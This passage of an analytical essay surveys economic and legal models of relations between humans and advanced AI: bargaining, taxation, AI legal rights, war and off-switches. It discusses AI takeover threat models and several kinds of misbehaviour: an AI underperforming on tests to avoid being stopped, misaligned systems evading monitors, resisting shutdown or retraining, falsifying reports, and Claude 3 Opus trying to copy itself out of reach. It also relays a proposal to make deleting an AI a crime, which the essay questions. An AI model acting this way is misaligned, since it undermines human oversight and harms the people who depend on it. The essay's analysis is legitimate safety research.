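People's threat to produce nothing works only if the AI can't force them to work. Thompson considers slavery, and argues that a patient owner would give its slaves food, healthcare and education wherever this raised their output enough. But this protects people only as far as looking after them is profitable. Some Caribbean sugar planters found it cheaper to buy new slaves than to keep their existing slaves alive.

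Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't credibly punish the AI, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is too impatient to preserve what they will produce later. This usefully corrects the idea that power and misalignment are enough for disaster, but it doesn't show that disaster is unlikely, because the three conditions may occur together. If a single AI were dominant, people could neither punish it nor flee, and would have to rely on its patience.

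### What bargaining guarantees

If a patient AI taxed people heavily, they would survive, but they might be worse off than if nobody had built it. Mohseni uses two benchmarks to make this precise. The no-interaction baseline is what each party would have without the other, which for humans means life before AI. The disagreement point is what each party would get if bargaining failed.

Suppose the technicians had a standard of living of 100 before the theorem-proving system arrived. If they refuse its terms, it will outbid them for land and electricity, and their standard of living will fall to 40. The system offers them 50, and they accept without a fight because 50 is better than 40. But they now have half of what they had before. A rational bargainer never accepts less than its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal, but a powerful partner can lower that point far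 below what the bargainer started with.

To predict the terms, Mohseni uses a version of the bargaining solution that John Nash published in 1950. If *u*<sub>H</sub> and *u*<sub>A</sub> are the payoffs to humans and the AI, and *d*<sub>H</sub> and *d*<sub>A</sub> are their disagreement points, the parties choose the division that maximises

(*u*<sub>H</sub> − *d*<sub>H</sub>)<sup>1−*p*</sup> × (*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>)<sup>*p*</sup>,

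where *p* is the AI's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. This covers advantages such as patience and speed. The baseline doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only for judging the result, since Mohseni calls the relationship mutualistic if both sides end up above their baselines.

### When exchange can leave both sides better off

The two sides in Mohseni's model divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share *x*, and the AI gets the rest. The terms they reach depend on five quantities:

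- Capability, *κ*, is how much of its goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources at full productivity.
- Independence, *θ*, is the share of that productivity the AI would keep without human help. It is 0 for an AI that can do nothing without people and 1 for an AI that doesn't need them.
- Alignment, *α*, is the weight the AI gives to human welfare, with 1 − *α* left for its own goal.
- *x*<sub>h</sub> is the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI.
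- *x*<sub>w</sub> is the share that sustains the human work and institutions the AI relies on.

Suppose that the AI doesn't care about people, so *α* is 0. The condition for a deal that benefits both sides then follows in a few steps:

1. If the AI keeps everything and does without human help, it achieves *κθ*.
2. If it gives humans a share *x* that is enough to sustain their work, it achieves *κ*(1 − *x*).
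3. The AI therefore gains from the deal only if *κ*(1 − *x*) > *κθ*, which means that *x* < 1 − *θ*.
4. Humans gain only if *x* > *x*<sub>h</sub>.
5. A share can meet both conditions and sustain human work only if *θ* < 1 − max(*x*<sub>h</sub>, *x*<sub>w</sub>).

Capability cancels out in the third step because a more capable AI gets more both from human help and from the resources it would have to give up in exchange. Exchange could therefore in principle keep benefiting people however capable AI became, if AI stayed dependent enough on them.

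For his calculations, Mohseni sets human welfare at *u*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) = 1 − e<sup>−*sx*</sup>, where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have all the resources and *s* is 1, so their baseline, *b*<sub>H</sub>, is 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive, people need only a quarter of them to live as well as before, so *x*<sub>h</sub> is 0.25.

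Suppose also that 5% of resources is enough to sustain human work. Exchange can then benefit both sides as long as *θ* is below 0.75. If *θ* is 0.6, the AI will give up to 40% of resources for human help, and people need 25% to live as well as before, so any share in between leaves both better off. If *θ* is 0.8, the AI will give at most 20%, which brings human welfare down to about 0.55. People would still account for a fifth of the AI's output, yet they would be worse off than before it existed. Comparative advantage means only that people add something, but for both sides to gain here, what people add must be worth more to the AI than the 25% of resources they need.

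### How bargaining power changes the terms

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives them just enough to stop them from refusing or just enough to keep them working, whichever is more. Suppose a breakdown in bargaining would leave people with half their former welfare. In the example, an AI with overwhelming bargaining power could then get their full cooperation by giving them about 9.5% of resources, which would leave them half as well off as before. It could do this even if it could not function at all without them.

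Mohseni illustrates the danger with an example in which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together, as does the harm humans would suffer if bargaining failed. Terms that benefit both sides remain possible until *θ* reaches about 0.67. But the terms people actually get fall below their baseline when *θ* is only about 0.34, while the AI still depends on them for two-thirds of its productivity. He chose the numbers for illustration, so they don't predict when this would happen. But the example shows that people who wait for AI to become self-sufficient could notice the problem much too late.

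Competition between AIs would help people, as Thompson argues, but the benefit is limited. In Mohseni's model, rival AIs bid up the human share only until it reaches 1 − *θ*. If *θ* is 0.9, people get at most 10%, no matter how many AIs are bidding.

If the AI can buy the same work from any of several groups, the groups will undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. Mohseni divides the population into an elite 5% that controls computing and everyone else. The elite stays above its baseline until *θ* passes 0.92, even if the AI has no concern for it. The rest need an AI with an *α* of 0.81 to stay above theirs when *θ* is only 0.5. This gap comes entirely from his assumptions that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. Those assumptions seem reasonable for people the AI can easily replace, but the exact figures mean little.

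People can also get better terms by threatening to cause damage. Suppose an AI with a *κ* of 100 no longer needs people, but they could destroy 30 units of its output. It would give them up to 30% of resources to avoid this, which is more than the 25% they need. If *κ* rises to 1,000 and people can still destroy only 30 units, it would give them at most 3%. This protects people in the same way as punishment in Thompson's first case, and the protection weakens unless their ability to do damage grows as fast as *κ*. The relationship also wouldn't be mutualistic, since the AI would do better without people and would have a reason to disarm them.

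People who expected their terms to get worse might stop AI development while they still could, even if continuing could have left both sides better off. The AI could promise to keep today's terms, but people would have no reason to believe it, because it would gain by breaking the promise once it was stronger. Economists call this a commitment problem. In Mohseni's example, where *α* measures how much the AI cares about people, they stop development even though both sides could have done better in 65% of the later situations he considers if *α* is 0, and in 86% if *α* is 0.8. A moderately caring AI makes the problem worse because it has already given people more to lose. The problem disappears in this example only when *α* is close to 1.

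Thompson is more hopeful about promises. Kings have sometimes accepted limits on their power so that their subjects would invest more, and he thinks an AI might bind itself to a fixed tax for the same reason. The AI would have a reason to make this promise credible only while it wanted what people produced.

People would also need to know how capable the AI was before deciding whether to stop it. An AI that expected them to stop it would have an incentive to underperform on tests. In Mohseni's model, even an aligned AI has this incentive, so evidence that an AI was hiding its abilities wouldn't show that it was misaligned.

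### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once *θ* reaches 1, the AI is fully independent of people, and if it doesn't care about them, every unit of resources it leaves them is a net loss to it. Mohseni calls a relationship an exchange mutualism if it would benefit both sides even without the AI caring about people, and a care mutualism if the mutual benefit depends on the AI caring. Only care mutualism is possible with a fully independent AI.

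We can work out how much care this takes. Leaving people the share *x*<sub>h</sub> costs the AI *κx*<sub>h</sub> of its own goal, to which it gives a weight of 1 − *α*. In return, human welfare rises from zero to *b*<sub>H</sub>, to which it gives a weight of *α*. The AI comes out ahead only if *αb*<sub>H</sub> > (1 − *α*)*κx*<sub>h</sub>, which means that

*α* > *κx*<sub>h</sub> / (*κx*<sub>h</sub> + *b*<sub>H</sub>).

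Mohseni proves that this is a lower bound however bargaining power is divided, provided that each extra unit of resources benefits people no more than the one before. If *x*<sub>h</sub> is 0.25 and *b*<sub>H</sub> is about 0.63, *α* must be at least about 0.80 when *κ* is 10, and 0.98 when *κ* is 100. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, these minimums rise to about 0.87 and 0.99.

These numbers depend on the units chosen for human welfare and the AI's goal, so an *α* of 0.80 doesn't correspond to any familiar degree of kindness. But for any fixed choice of units, the required *α* approaches 1 as *κx*<sub>h</sub> grows. This result, Mohseni's most alarming, depends on the AI having an insatiable goal. Extra resources would be worth more to the theorem-proving system as it got better at using them. An AI with the goal of proving a fixed list of a million theorems would eventually finish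 the list, however capable it became.

Mohseni compared the two kinds of goal across 16,384 combinations of parameters. In 294 of these, the AI had high independence and bargaining power, and people had a lot to lose from a conflict. The median *α* required in those 294 was 0.984 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and 0.511 if it didn't. If the value didn't grow, no combination required an *α* of 0.9 or more. Training AI to have goals it can finish might therefore do as much good as making it care more.

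Growth in human productivity would also help. Suppose *κ* rises from 10 to 100, but AI also makes resources in human hands 40 times as productive as before AI, instead of 4 times. Then *x*<sub>h</sub> falls from 0.25 to 0.025, *κx*<sub>h</sub> stays at 2.5, and the lower bound on *α* stays at 0.80. Mohseni doubts this could continue for long, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

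Expanding into space wouldn't lower the bound. If the AI's resources grow a billionfold, the share people need becomes a billion times smaller, but *κ*, which measures what the AI can do with the whole supply, becomes a billion times larger, so their product stays the same. Christiano's slight concern would therefore be enough only for an AI that set aside a fraction of its resources for people.

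People might also want the power to correct the AI, and then a satiable goal isn't enough. Let *c* be the weight people put on control, between 0 and 1, *ρ* the chance that full control would lead them to correct the AI, and *g* how far the AI is achieving its goal, up to a maximum of 1. If the AI has all the bargaining power and no amount of consumption would make up for losing control entirely, people end up above their baseline only if

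*α* ≥ *ρg* / (*ρg* + *c*).

With *c* at 0.3, *ρ* at 0.2 and *g* at 1, *α* has to be at least 0.4. If better oversight raises *ρ* to 0.6, the requirement rises to about 0.67. An AI has more reason to resist oversight that is likely to change what it does, so it has to care more about people to accept that oversight.

### Whether caring AI systems would be outcompeted

So far the AI has been a single party, but developers copy, modify and retire AI systems all the time. An aligned system leaves some resources to people, and a misaligned one can keep them. Mohseni supposes that systems multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Let *x*<sub>a</sub> be the share that aligned systems leave to people, *q* the chance that monitors catch a misaligned system, and *σ* the fraction of its resources they then take away. A few misaligned systems will spread through an aligned population if and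 only if

*σq* < *x*<sub>a</sub>.

Suppose aligned systems leave 25% of their resources to people. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 60% of the resources of those they catch, misaligned systems lose 30% on average. That is more than aligned systems give up, so misaligned systems die out. If they get better at hiding and monitors catch only 40% of them, their average loss falls to 24%, and they spread.

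The monitors may themselves be AI systems from the same population. Detection then gets worse as misaligned systems become more common, because fewer honest monitors remain. If *q*<sub>0</sub> is the chance of detection when every monitor is aligned, the tipping point is

*z* = 1 − *x*<sub>a</sub> / (*σq*<sub>0</sub>),

where *z* is the misaligned share of the population. With *x*<sub>a</sub> at 0.25, *σ* at 0.5 and *q*<sub>0</sub> at 0.8, the tipping point is 37.5%. Misaligned systems die out if they start below that share and take over if they start above it. A single bad release that many companies adopted at once could push the population past this point, even if the monitors had dealt easily with every earlier case.

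This is close to the debate between Hendrycks and Boudry about whether AI will evolve like wild or domestic animals. In Mohseni's model, a sanction is any loss that a misaligned system suffers, including being retired by its developer or losing customers. Breeding AI for good behaviour therefore works in the model if breeders can recognise bad behaviour often enough. A single AI that is kind to humans would be a poor substitute, because other AIs could leave it to support people alone, and it would fall behind as it gave away resources that they kept.

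### Where the two models part

Mohseni concludes that mutualism can't replace alignment. He derives from his model that an AI that neither needs nor fears people will keep them above their baseline only if it cares about them. But he assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will become more independent and people's threats will matter less to it. If new jobs that only people could do kept appearing, *θ* might stay low and exchange could go on benefiting people. The result about selection also assumes that systems spread faster when they keep more resources.

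Thompson has no equivalent of *θ*. His AI always wants what people produce, because he expects it to have better uses for its processing power than making zinc. His case for taxation depends on this. In the earlier example, the AI could take 6 units of zinc each period as a tax, or steal 10 now and get only 2 per period after that. Now suppose it has robots that can run the mines without people and produce 8 units per period. If it seizes the mines, it gets 10 units now and 8 per period after that, so it gets more in every period than it would by taxing. Patience no longer protects people, because the more the AI values future zinc, the more it gains by seizing the mines.

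Payment in advance fails in the same way if the AI can do at least as well without human zinc. *I* is then at least as large as *E*, so the condition requires *β* to be at least 1, which is impossible for an AI that discounts later deliveries at all.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that has no interest in what people own. It would have little reason to steal, although it might pollute people's surroundings, and he suggests that they could pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they would pay with, since the AI doesn't want anything they have. Mohseni agrees that an AI that could get all it wanted without taking anything from people might leave them as well off as before, even though mutualism would be over.

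Thompson and Mohseni also set different standards for success. Thompson asks whether the AI would take everything, while Mohseni asks whether people would be better off than before AI. An AI that taxed people heavily would meet the first standard but might well fail the second. So both could be right about an AI that still needed zinc from humans. Once it no longer did, Thompson's arguments for restraint would mostly stop applying.

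How soon that might happen is very uncertain. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed watching for a "self-sufficient" population of AI systems, with its own mines, chip factories, power stations and robots, that could go on multiplying if every human died. She thinks it more likely than not that such a population will exist within ten years. It might still produce more with human help, so *θ* could be below 1 even though the population could survive without people.

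Cotra debates this forecast with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years below 10%, with a median of 50 years. He points to sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier but still aren't everywhere. He also thinks robots are far from matching human hands or lasting as long as human bodies. Cotra expects robots' limited intelligence to be the bigger obstacle, and companies to work hard to overcome it because chip production is so valuable.

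Cotra and Lee also discuss a halfway stage, in which AI still needs some people but directs them through cameras and earpieces. Cotra raises the possibility that a few thousand people would be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because workers have to be on site in places such as a mine in Chile. But the number of workers may matter less than how easily the AI can replace each one. In Mohseni's model, millions of people who only followed the AI's instructions would have little bargaining power unless they acted together. A few thousand chip engineers with knowledge that nobody had written down might have a great deal.

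### What happened to mitochondria

At least one very unequal partnership in biology has lasted. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in our cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells well over a billion years ago. They can't leave, but a cell that starved them would soon run short of energy. The cell seems a lot like Thompson's settled bandit, who looks after the village because he lives on what it produces.

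But mitochondria survived on their host's terms. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016) reports that between 1,000 and 3,000 of the original bacterium's genes disappeared or moved to the host's nucleus as it became part of the cell. *The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer* (Kelly, 2021) found that moving a gene often saves the cell energy, because a cell has many more copies of the mitochondrial genome than of its own. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* calls this transfer the ultimate form of central control, and adds that the host can also send its partner proteins that serve the host's interests. If people were to AI as mitochondria are to cells, they would last a long time, but the AI would decide how they reproduced and what they became.

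*Monocercomonoides*, a group of single-celled organisms that live in the guts of animals, has lost its mitochondria altogether. Guts contain little oxygen for mitochondria to use, and many microbes in such places have only shrunken remnants of them. They keep these remnants because they still do an essential job, usually assembling the clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need. Karnkowska and Hampl report that *Monocercomonoides* has no trace of a mitochondrion, and that genes of bacterial origin let it assemble these clusters elsewhere in the cell.

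The organism probably acquired the replacement genes before it lost its mitochondrion. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* supports this with evidence from the organism's closest relative, *Paratrimastix pyriformis*, which has the replacement genes and still has a remnant of its mitochondrion. In Mohseni's terms, independence rose until the host no longer needed its partner, and then the partner's share fell to zero. Something similar happened to horses when tractors replaced them.

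Mitochondria are rarely lost, which is better news for people. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* confirms the loss in three species, but traces it to a single lineage about 100 million years ago. *Paratrimastix* acquired the replacement genes but kept its mitochondrial remnant, which still helps process amino acids. Karnkowska and Hampl also describe the parasite *Entamoeba histolytica*, whose remnant neither produces energy nor assembles iron-sulphur clusters. The parasite probably keeps it for the sulphur compounds it needs to form cysts. A host may need another way to do every essential job its partner does before it can lose that partner, and people do thousands of jobs for AI.

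But a cell can't look for replacements for its mitochondria, and *Monocercomonoides* got its new genes by chance. AI companies are already trying to automate as much of their work as they can, and an AI that wanted to be independent could list everything it still needed people for and find a way to replace them in each task. The history of mitochondria is therefore a poor guide to how long AI will need people. It is a better guide to what may happen to a partner that nobody cares about once it is no longer needed.

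## Contracts, property and legal rights for AI systems

People who can no longer work usually keep their homes and savings, because the law protects their property whether or not anyone needs their work. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson hoped that law could protect humanity in the same way. He argued that people should worry less about giving robots the right values and more about sharing a good system of law with them.

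Hanson compared this to moving abroad. Someone choosing a country cares whether they can earn a living there and whether it controls theft and violence, and probably won't check surveys of its people's values. While robots still found human skills useful, people could trade with them. Once robots became vastly more capable, people would be like retirees abroad, living on what they owned. Hanson thought people could live well if robots kept the peace with them under the same law that robots used among themselves.

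If an AI seized people's savings, weaker AIs might worry about losing their own, which would give them some reason to object. But a legal system can protect some people and exclude others. Slaveholders in the American South enforced contracts with one another while denying the people they enslaved any right to own property. AIs could easily tell humans from AIs, and might keep laws that protected only AIs.

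### Why each side might attack first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans should act first by extending some of their own law to AI. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. It concerns misaligned systems of moderate power, which humans can't reliably control but could still defeat in a conflict.

Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. If a system shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the owner has good reason to delete or retrain the first one, and the police and courts would take the owner's side. The system can't pursue its goals once it has been deleted, so it has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The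 AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. It does better by attacking in both cases, so attacking is its dominant strategy. The game is symmetrical, so humans should attack too. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each.

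The result depends on how the payoffs rank, not on their exact values. If a surprise attack yielded only 2,500 because it destroyed so much, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation might be more like this. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve, so their model is more useful for testing remedies than for showing that conflict is likely.

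Threatening to punish the AI, for example with a fine, wouldn't deter it, because it already expects humans to delete it if they can and so has nothing to lose.

### Why a right not to be harmed is not enough

A law might forbid people from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent, but still let its owner make it work nearly all the time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, if the AI submits to this, its payoff is 1,500 and the humans' is 3,500. The AI submits because attacking would reduce its payoff to 1,000, and humans keep exploiting it because leaving it alone would reduce theirs to 3,000.

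Oddly, this peace protects people only while they exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking but only 3,000 by keeping the peace.

It is also fragile. Let *V* be what humans would gain by attacking an AI that didn't fight back, and *t* the part of this that the new rights transfer to the AI. The AI obeys only if *t* > 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting it to ignoring it only if *V* − *t* > 3,000. Both can hold only if

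*V* > 4,000.

If *V* is 3,999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer can fix it.

The AI would also have to believe that the rights would last. Humans would bear the full cost of these rights and could therefore gain by repealing them, so an AI that expected repeal would have reason to attack first. Humans would also have to provide *t*, and they have rarely made large sacrifices for other species. Salib and Goldstein point to factory farming, which remains legal although many people accept that animals suffer.

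### How small trades change the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. Suppose some goods are worth 1 unit to a seller and 6 to a buyer, who agrees to pay 3. The trade leaves each with 3. Without courts, the buyer could take the goods and refuse to pay, or the seller could take the money and keep the goods. Each would expect the other to cheat, so they wouldn't trade. If courts make a cheat pay damages and legal costs, both do better by keeping the bargain.

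An AI could agree to invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. At present, its customer could withhold the computing time and its owner could confiscate whatever it earned, so it needs enforceable contracts and property rights. It also needs the right to sue, since otherwise people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition as an example of confiscation discouraging trade. The Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants couldn't recover what these merchants owed them, and became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese traders.

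A single contract in which humans and AI promised never to attack each other wouldn't work, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce a series of smaller contracts, such as one for each new vaccine. In the model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from every trade, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack.

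This calculation gives future trades the same value as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that isn't always true. If each trade is worth *δ* times as much as the one before, where *δ* is below 1, even an endless series is worth only

3 / (1 − *δ*).

This exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. An AI that traded once a day could discount the future by about 20% a year and still prefer peace, but one that traded once a year could discount it by only 0.06%. The two sides also mustn't know which trade will be the last. If they did, each would have reason to attack just before it and, expecting that, to attack before the previous trade instead.

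A more serious problem is that the model gives an attacker a one-time payoff of 5,000, although a victorious AI would presumably go on using the data centres and land it had taken. If these were worth more to the AI each year than trade, patience wouldn't protect people, as in the example of the zinc mines. In Mohseni's model, the gains from trade vanish as AI becomes independent.

Even if trade is worth more than war, peace isn't guaranteed. Salib and Goldstein point out that their final game has two stable outcomes. If each side expects the other to trade, both trade, and if each expects an attack, both attack. Let *V* now be the total value of peaceful trade to each side, and *p* the chance that the other side will keep the peace. Trading is worth *pV*, while attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is therefore better only if

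*p* > 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

If *V* is 6,000, each side has to be more than 50% confident in the other, but if *V* is 14,000, 10% is enough. Salib and Goldstein think the law could supply some of this confidence, because granting AI rights would show that people understand the value of trade and intend to continue it.

Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases was about to stop needing the other.

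### AIs that need nothing from humans

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain every AI. If the first AI considered for rights could defeat humans at almost no risk and had no use for their work, granting it rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." A weaker AI might also attack if energy were its limiting resource, since people need energy to live.

They do think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it stopped gaining from peace. It would need weapons that killed people without damaging anything it wanted, and that worked too quickly for people to destroy their own resources in response. They also argue from comparative advantage that people could remain worth hiring long after AI is better at every job, though they accept that this isn't guaranteed.

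In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, a shorter version of the argument, Salib and Goldstein (2024) wrote that the incentives for peace fail only once trade between humans and AI becomes impossible. This is too optimistic, because taking a person's resources can be more profitable than trading with him. The technician could still sell repairs worth $15 a day, but his food and electricity were worth $40 to the system.

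### Why humans and AI might go to war anyway

Goldstein is less hopeful in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. He uses a bargaining model that political scientists developed to explain why countries fight even though war destroys things they could have shared. Suppose AI would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of all resources. AI can then expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and humans (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so both sides always prefer some division of the whole to war. For example, if each side is equally likely to win and war would destroy 20% of resources, each can expect 40% from fighting, but would get 50% from an even, peaceful split.

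The two sides may fail to find such a deal if they disagree about who would win. Suppose that the AI puts its chance at 70%, while humans put it at 30%. Each side expects to get 56% by fighting, and no deal can give 56% to both. In general, no deal is possible if the two sides are both optimistic and their estimates of *p* differ by more than

*d* / (1 − *d*),

which is 25 percentage points if *d* is 20%.

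Goldstein calls this an information failure and thinks it is especially likely between humans and AI. Multiple-choice test scores are weak evidence of who would win a war, and there has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from. Some people may also refuse to believe that software could be a serious opponent, and each side would have reason to bluff.

Legal rights could give people something to offer an AI in return for information. Salib and Goldstein would make an AI's rights conditional on its reporting how it used its computing power and cooperating with monitors. Trade would also increase the share of value that war would destroy. If that share rose from 20% to 40%, the two sides could disagree by up to 67 percentage points about their chances of winning and a deal would still be possible. But the AI's reports would have to be accurate, and an AI planning an attack would have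 the most reason to falsify them.

The other cause of war is a commitment problem, like the one that leads people to stop AI development in Mohseni's example. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent Iraq from becoming more powerful.

Suppose that AI has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and will have an 80% chance from next year on. War would permanently destroy 20% of resources, and all the later years together are worth ten times as much as this one. If people fight now, they can expect

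0.7 × 0.8 × 11 = 6.16.

If people wait, the AI can insist on at least 64% of everything from next year on, because it could expect that much from war. People would then get at most 1 + 0.36 × 10 = 4.6, even if they kept everything this year. If the AI promised people 60% every year and kept its promise, both sides would do better than by fighting now. But next year the AI could get more by breaking the promise, so people have reason to attack now.

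Trade could help here too, by making war more destructive. If war destroyed 40% of resources, people could expect only 4.62 from fighting now and might get as much as 6.2 by waiting. This works only while the AI would also lose a lot from war. Once robots can replace human workers, it loses little by ending trade with people, and the commitment problem returns. Rights might make that happen sooner, because an AI could spend its earnings on becoming more powerful. Goldstein treats contract and property rights as one remedy among several, and also wants limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow.

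He also suggests giving AI its own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Human enemies have often limited their wars by stopping at a coastline or sparing each other's civilians. But AI may have no civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities. A border would at least give both sides an obvious place to stop.

### A social contract with AI

Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that trying to control AI by force will eventually produce the conflict it is meant to prevent. An AI that expects people to retrain or delete it if it reveals its goals has reason to hide them. She cites experiments on Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. In one set-up, the model learned of training that conflicted with its values and tried to copy itself out of the company's reach 35–80% of the time when it had the opportunity. Without information about the new training, it did so only 0.5%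 of the time.

Sekatskaya proposes a "synthetic social contract" that would give advanced AI systems legal personhood and at least two rights. A right to continuity would make deleting such a system a crime. Property rights would let it own its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the computing power it needs to exist. In return, it would obey the law, pay taxes and be liable for harm. She wants people to extend these rights gradually, as each side proves trustworthy to the other.

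She gives several reasons why a superintelligence might keep the contract once it had what it wanted. It might have come to value human interests as part of its own character, and choose to keep that concern. Many AIs would need legal protection from one another, so they would help people stop any AI that tried to take over. AI trained on human culture would probably have more varied goals than making paperclips. And war would endanger the factories and power stations that AI relied on.

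The last reason is temporary, because AI could learn to run the factories itself. The AIs might also protect one another and leave people out, as in the objection to Hanson. Although the experiments on Claude suggest that threatening a model's values can make it resist, they don't show that a model with secure rights would cooperate. Sekatskaya says no arrangement can guarantee peace, but she regards permanent control as certain to fail, which is a strong claim given that it rests partly on experiments with a model from 2024.

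Her contract would also let people find out less about an AI than Salib and Goldstein's proposal would. She thinks the law should judge an AI by what it does, as it judges people, without policing its thoughts. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI a general right to privacy, because it could use privacy to develop dangerous abilities in secret. They would also deny it rights to improve or copy itself freely. Their version seems safer on Goldstein's account of war, because secrecy makes it harder for the two sides to agree on who would win.

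### Giving AI what it wants when this is cheap

Some AI safety researchers suggest that developers satisfy an AI's unintended preferences where this takes few resources. This wouldn't require changing the law. For example, if a model wants to avoid deletion, its developer could store its weights after retiring it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. One of its reasons was that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

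An AI that already has most of what it wants has little to gain from a risky takeover, as in Carlsmith's example of the single paperclip. An AI that cared only about its weights surviving, and was confident the company would keep them, would do better to trust the company.

This works only for some preferences. If a system has an insatiable goal, such as proving theorems, giving it a little computing power won't remove its reason to take the rest. The AI also has to believe the promise. The offer won't persuade it if it thinks the company will go bankrupt, or that it could protect its weights more reliably by seizing power. Rewarding a model for making threats might also encourage it to demand more, so developers would do better to make the offer before any threat and withdraw it if the model behaved dangerously.

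### Whether people could still switch AI off

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, told the Guardian in December 2025 that granting AI rights would be a huge mistake. He was worried by signs of self-preservation in experiments, and said that rights would eventually prevent people from shutting AI down. He compared granting rights to offering citizenship to aliens who turned out to be hostile.

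Bengio's objection clearly applies to Sekatskaya's contract, which would make deleting an AI a crime and forbid retraining it without its consent. The objection applies less to Salib and Goldstein's proposal, but an AI that could sue anyone who deliberately destroyed it would still be harder to shut down than one that was legally property.

Rights and an off-switch might work better together than either would alone. Salib and Goldstein would let people keep the means to hurt an AI that attacked them, and they point out that an off-switch needn't be perfect to deter an attack. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 4,000 to an AI and a surprise attack is worth 5,000. A switch with a 30% chance of stopping the attack and leaving the AI with nothing would reduce the expected value of attacking to 3,500, so the AI would prefer to trade. Without rights, the same switch would be a weaker deterrent, because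 the AI would have less to lose. Salib and Goldstein also mention a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt AI much more than it hurt people.

But people could use the off-switch on an AI that had done nothing wrong. Goldstein observes that an AI that agrees to an off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, and has to trust people not to take advantage of this. He compares it to the Golan Heights, where compromise was especially difficult because whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage.

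The law could narrow the problem by letting people shut an AI down in an emergency, provided they justify it in court afterwards and preserve the AI's weights in the meantime. An AI that mainly wanted to survive might accept this. The theorem-proving system might not, since it proves nothing while it is switched off. The arrangement would work only while people could operate the switch and the AI couldn't disable it.

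### Whether AI would use its property to outgrow humans

An AI with property rights could become rich without breaking any law. If AIs owned 0.1% of the world's wealth and doubled their holdings every year, while human wealth grew by 3% a year, they would own more than half of the world's wealth in a little over ten years. They could then buy influence or weapons, or outbid people for land and energy.

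Salib and Goldstein reply that the balance of wealth matters less than whether the AI would gain more from attacking than from continuing to trade. They also argue that rights would make AI easier to regulate, because it would have something to lose. The law could forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence, or from improving their own abilities without human oversight. An AI that broke these rules could lose money or be barred from certain kinds of business. They want the penalty to depend on how much the violation would help the AI escape human control, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet.

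They accept that rights could make matters worse by delaying a war until AI was certain to win. This would require a moderately powerful AI to use its rights to become so strong that it no longer feared or needed people. They still think rights are more likely to reduce the risk than increase it, because their model predicts war anyway if AI has no rights. But that prediction depends on their choice to model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. If peace was already possible without rights, giving AI the means to become that strong could create a new danger.

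### Who would enforce the law

A contract is worth little unless someone can make both sides keep it. Today, a court can order a company to pay, and the state is strong enough to enforce the order. If AIs became stronger than the state, people would have legal rights that nobody could enforce. Salib and Goldstein answer that the law also coordinates behaviour. Judges, police officers and company managers usually follow it because they expect others to, so a change in the law can change what millions of people do before anyone uses force.

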